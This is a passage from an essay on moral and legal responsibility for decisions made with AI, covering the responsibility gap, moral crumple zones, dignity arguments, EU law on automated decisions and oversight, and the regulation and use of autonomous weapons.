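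Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an AI-flown aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the air force that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and the officer who sent it out did not choose this target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that an army fights justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

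However, being unable to predict a particular harm is often a poor excuse. A woman who lets an aggressive dog off its lead in a playground cannot know which child it will bite, but she is responsible for the bite because she took the risk. Designers, commanders and managers can accept responsibility in advance for using a machine whose exact behaviour they cannot foresee. In Sparrow's example, an officer decided to send the aircraft after someone above him had decided to buy it.

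Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defend a related reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They think governments could decide how often a weapon may fail, much as they set safety standards for bridges. Engineers build a bridge to withstand floods up to a certain size. If a larger flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is to blame, but people still think bridges should be built. They expect a public authority to choose a sensible standard and the engineers to meet it. Some deaths caused by the weapon would still be nobody's fault, but this is also true of some deaths caused by human soldiers.

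These replies are even stronger for AI advice, because a person has to accept the advice before anything happens. The health board's members could have asked how the model performed in rural areas, and they could have voted against closure. If they did neither, they are responsible for that, whatever the model's developers did. The greater danger for a board is that everyone blames the doctor who signed the review.

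### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even though they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

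In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator behind the wheel, had been looking at her phone. The investigators named her distraction as the immediate cause, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no criminal charge against Uber.

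Vasquez did something wrong, so she was not purely a scapegoat. But her job was to watch a car that mostly drove itself and to react within seconds when it failed, which people do badly. Uber's managers chose that arrangement, and they could have kept the emergency braking on.

Assigning responsibility in advance is fair only if the person who receives it also has the power to exercise it. A hospital can make a doctor responsible for 120 AI recommendations a day, but that leaves her at most four minutes for each in an eight-hour shift. If she misses something, the manager who set that number should answer for it too.

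### The dignity argument

The philosopher Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that something can be missing even when an AI system reaches the same decision as human experts would have. If a court sends a man to prison for life, he deserves a judge who understands what the sentence means for him and takes it on as her own. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. A judge who merely reads out a program's answer does not bear it, and so denies the man "recognition respect", the respect that people deserve simply as human moral agents.

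Susienka focuses mainly on people who already have duties to one another, such as a doctor and her patient. She accepts that AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but she doubts that they can take responsibility, because they lack self-consciousness and the vulnerability of someone who could fall ill or go to prison.

She also thinks that people who hand over such decisions lose a chance to question the rules they apply. A judge who has to pass a harsh sentence week after week may begin to doubt that the law should be so harsh. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who thinks that in a free society every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to obey it. A program trained on earlier sentences would go on applying the law as it stands. A defender of the results premise has reason to care, because judges who stop questioning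 a bad law may leave it in place for longer.

Susienka goes too far in objecting that AI judges people by statistics about others, and that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". A doctor who recommends an operation because 90% of similar patients recover is also relying on statistics about others, and her patient would be unwise to ignore the figure. Humans can also fail Susienka's test, since a tired judge who deals with a defendant in three minutes without looking up has not recognised him in any meaningful sense.

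A patient may also prefer whichever decision is more accurate. If an AI system finds 95 of every 100 skin cancers and a dermatologist finds 90, a woman with a changing mole may reasonably want the system to decide. It would be odd to tell her that respect for her dignity requires the less accurate decision. Susienka concedes that some people may want an AI to decide, particularly if they have suffered from biased officials, and she does not think others should stop them. She also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, as long as people admit what they are giving up.

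The woman may be able to get both accuracy and recognition. Her dermatologist could accept the system's finding, tell her the result in person and answer her questions. Susienka would ask whether the dermatologist had endorsed the finding or was only passing it on. If the dermatologist cannot check the finding, she is deferring to the system, but people can take responsibility for deferring. A father who agrees to an operation on his daughter cannot check the surgeon's reasoning, but he takes responsibility for trusting the surgeon. The dermatologist can do the same if she knows the system's record and is ready to explain why she relied on it.

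This solution works less well in court, where a judge must also give the prisoner reasons for the decision and cannot just say that the system is usually right.

### Danaher's case for handing over tragic choices

John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, thinks people should sometimes give up the burden that Susienka wants them to carry. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) starts from choices in which every option sacrifices something important. People can pretend that such a choice was not tragic, make it and live with the guilt, or leave it to someone else, which only moves the guilt to that person. Danaher argues that the responsibility gap created by delegating the choice to a machine can be beneficial. The machine feels no guilt, so delegating to it can reduce the total burden, provided people accept that nobody will be fully responsible.

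Responsibility for a painful decision can be a burden. *Tragic Choices* (2009), by Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar, compared American and French parents whose babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents, who usually had to make the decision themselves, seemed to find it harder to cope than the French parents, whose doctors made it for them. In the paper's experiments, which used imagined cases, people also felt worse when they had made such a choice than when someone else had made it for them, though they still disliked giving up the choice.

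This supports part of Danaher's argument, because it suggests that delegation can spare people pain. But the French parents delegated to doctors, who could sit with them and explain. Nobody knows whether parents would feel the same relief if a machine had decided, or would instead torment themselves for letting it decide.

People also have to set up the machine. If a hospital uses a program to decide which of two patients gets its last intensive-care bed, someone must choose how much weight the program gives to age or the chance of recovery. That person makes the tragic choice in advance, for patients she will never meet. The choice may be easier to bear that way, which counts in Danaher's favour, but the responsibility has moved to her.

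His argument is strongest for people who never asked for the burden of deciding, such as the parents of a dying baby, and weaker for the chair of the health board, who accepted a post that involves hard decisions. If she tells the town that the model decided, she spares herself some guilt, but the families lose the one person they could question or vote out through their council. She may also be too ready to close the next unit, a danger Bernard Williams saw in politicians who feel no reluctance.

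### What the law requires

Under Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company or public body may not normally make a decision about a person "solely" by automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. It may do so when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law permits it or when the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

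A company could seemingly avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by asking an employee to approve whatever the machine recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar problem in December 2023. A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no protection, because SCHUFA could deny making any decision and the lender could say that a person had made it.

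The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as "high-risk", such as those that sort job applications or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

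As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The duties for systems used in hiring and credit were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now begin on 2 August 2028.

In September 2026, California adopted a law on firing decisions that AI makes alone. Any law limited to such decisions faces the difficulty in the SCHUFA case, because an employer might have a manager sign each dismissal without reading the file. A court would then have to look at what the manager actually did, including how long she took and how often she had disagreed with the system.

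Neither European provision would help the parents in the invented case much, even if they lived in the EU. Article 22 protects people from decisions about them as individuals, but closing a maternity unit affects a whole town. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not obviously include planning where hospitals offer care. The parents would have to rely on ordinary public law and on the people who appoint the board.

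### Whether oversight rules help

Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, thinks that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests they mostly cannot do. The experiments on human review of AI advice support this finding. He also argues that such policies make faulty systems seem more legitimate than they are, because an agency can answer its critics by saying that a person always has the final word.

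Suppose a city buys a program that flags possible welfare fraud, and an officer must approve each flag. If the officer approves nearly all of them, the program's errors remain, but the decisions appear to rest on human judgement and the officer becomes the person to blame. Susienka quotes Karen Yeung's 2019 report for the Council of Europe, in which she warned that reviewers may be reluctant to intervene and that companies may use them as scapegoats.

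Green proposes that institutions check the system before anyone uses it. The city would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show by experiment that its officers can catch the errors. The public or its representatives would then approve or reject the case. This places responsibility on people with real power over the system. But it takes time and money, and a small town might respond by leaving decisions with overworked officials whose errors nobody measures. Green's standard would be fairer if it required the same evidence about officials who decide without an algorithm.

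The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. Susienka lists him among its advocates, but his article *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) examines the main reasons for one and finds that none of them justifies it in general:

- Accuracy does not support the right if the machine makes fewer errors.
- People want to take part and to hear reasons, but many human officials offer neither, and an agency can let people submit evidence to an automated process.
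- People want decisions to fit their own case, but human officials also rely on generalisations.
- Automated decisions may harm people outside the case, but so may human ones.

Huq would give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. When a well-calibrated system gives 100 people a 10% risk of missing a court date, about 10 of them miss it. Someone could then ask a court to order tests of the system, which would often help more than having a second official look at the same score.

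Huq gives a good answer to people who want human deciders because they expect them to be more accurate or more attentive, but he does not answer Susienka, who objects even to correct decisions. Their disagreement is about the results premise. The right Huq proposes is clearly more useful for a parking fine, but it would be strange to tell a prisoner given a life sentence that he has no complaint because the machine was well calibrated.

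### Rules on military force

The AI Act does not cover systems that armies use exclusively for military purposes, so the gravest decisions depend on other rules. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone activates it. That person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, which is the loss of control that troubled Sparrow.

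The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. American officials have explained that a commander can also exercise judgement by deciding where, when and how to use a weapon. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the department can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need. People who authorise or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive therefore assigns responsibility in advance, as the reply to Matthias and Sparrow proposes. How well this works depends on what counts as "appropriate", which the department itself decides.

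In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed on a stricter principle for nuclear weapons, that human beings should keep control over the decision to use them. This was a political statement with no way to check whether either side complies. It also allows AI advice, so a leader could keep control in this sense and still have only minutes, as Petrov did, to decide whether to believe a machine.

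Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without deciding to negotiate binding rules. According to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, around 100 countries wanted such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention has 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

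The conference did agree to extend the work of the governments' group of experts, whose previous task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop the instrument itself and recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Until there is such a treaty, the ordinary law of war applies. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, take feasible precautions and avoid civilian harm that is out of proportion to the military advantage. To meet that last duty, someone must compare lives with military advantage, which is at least as hard as comparing safety with travel on a health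 board.

### What is known about AI in targeting

Armies have confirmed some uses of AI in targeting. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that AI had helped find targets for the American air strikes of 2 February 2024, which hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. She said that a person checked every step that involved AI. The Israeli army has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel, which helps analysts produce targets quickly.

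The best-known claims about a second Israeli system, Lavender, remain allegations. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

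If the officers' account is right, reviewing 1,000 names would take about five and a half hours, and about 100 of those names would be wrong. A person would have approved every strike, but checking that a target was male could not catch a man wrongly identified as a militant. If the army's account is right, the analysts made the decisions and can answer for them. Outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth without records of what the reviewers did.

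Even less is certain about weapons that attack without anyone's approval. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones that could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any drone had chosen and killed a person by itself. Activists claim that drones able to strike independently have been used in combat in a few places, AP reports. A News notes that public information often does not show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

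### Whether machines could spare civilians

There is also a serious moral argument for AI weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure. It does not panic or avenge a dead friend, and it could record what the people around it do. Arkin cited an American army survey from the Iraq war in which about 10% of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

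In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione and Castro (2026) note that drone pilots suffer from fatigue and emotional distress even when they are far from the battlefield, which slows their reactions and causes errors. They also warn that autonomous weapons can create a "moral buffer" and weaken the accountability that deters people from doing harm.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former American platoon leader, gives an example that supports parts of both arguments. About twenty hours into a battle in the Afghan mountains in August 2009, intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he let them fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two American soldiers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that it had been his decision and his responsibility.

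Ramos thinks an AI system that compared the reports and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting machines decide in close ground combat, because they cannot distinguish a child crouching by a road to play from one planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at sea or high in the air, where there are fewer things to misidentify. Arkin could answer that Ramos had every advantage and was still wrong, and that taking responsibility did not help the wounded men. But it mattered afterwards, because Ramos's commander knew whom to ask what had gone wrong, and Ramos could say which reports had misled him.

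Arkin's claim is about what machines could do, and nobody has published good evidence that they already do it. To test it, researchers would need to compare how many civilians machines and soldiers kill in similar fights, and armies rarely release the records needed for that. If the evidence did favour the machines, an army that refused to use them would owe an explanation to the families of civilians the machines would have spared.

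Religious leaders have objected on other grounds. Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 countries in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. His successor, Leo XIV, signed *Magnifica humanitas* on 15 May 2026. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) says it is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. It calls just war theory, the tradition on which Sparrow's argument depends, "now outdated", but keeps a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". Tobias Winright and colleagues reply in The Tablet's *Just war in the age of AI* (2026) that people still have to ask when self-defence permits armed force. A country's leaders must answer that question before anyone uses its weapons, whatever kind they are.

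The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks the debate has become too narrow. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) traces "responsibility" to a Latin word for making a pledge in return, and takes it to mean answering to the people an action affects. She argues that talk of "responsible AI" turns this relation between people into a list of legal requirements for a machine. A word's origin proves little about ethics, but her main point does not depend on it. She wants people to ask whether their current actions are likely to lead to a more violent future, as well as whether a weapon complies with the law.

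Her question raises a problem for Arkin. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army carries out 100 strikes a year and each kills two civilians on average. A new system halves the average to one, but it finds targets so quickly that the army carries out 300 strikes a year, and annual civilian deaths rise from 200 to 300. An investigator who examined each strike separately might find nothing wrong with any of them. To learn why 100 more civilians had died, the investigator would have to question the people who decided to triple the number of strikes.
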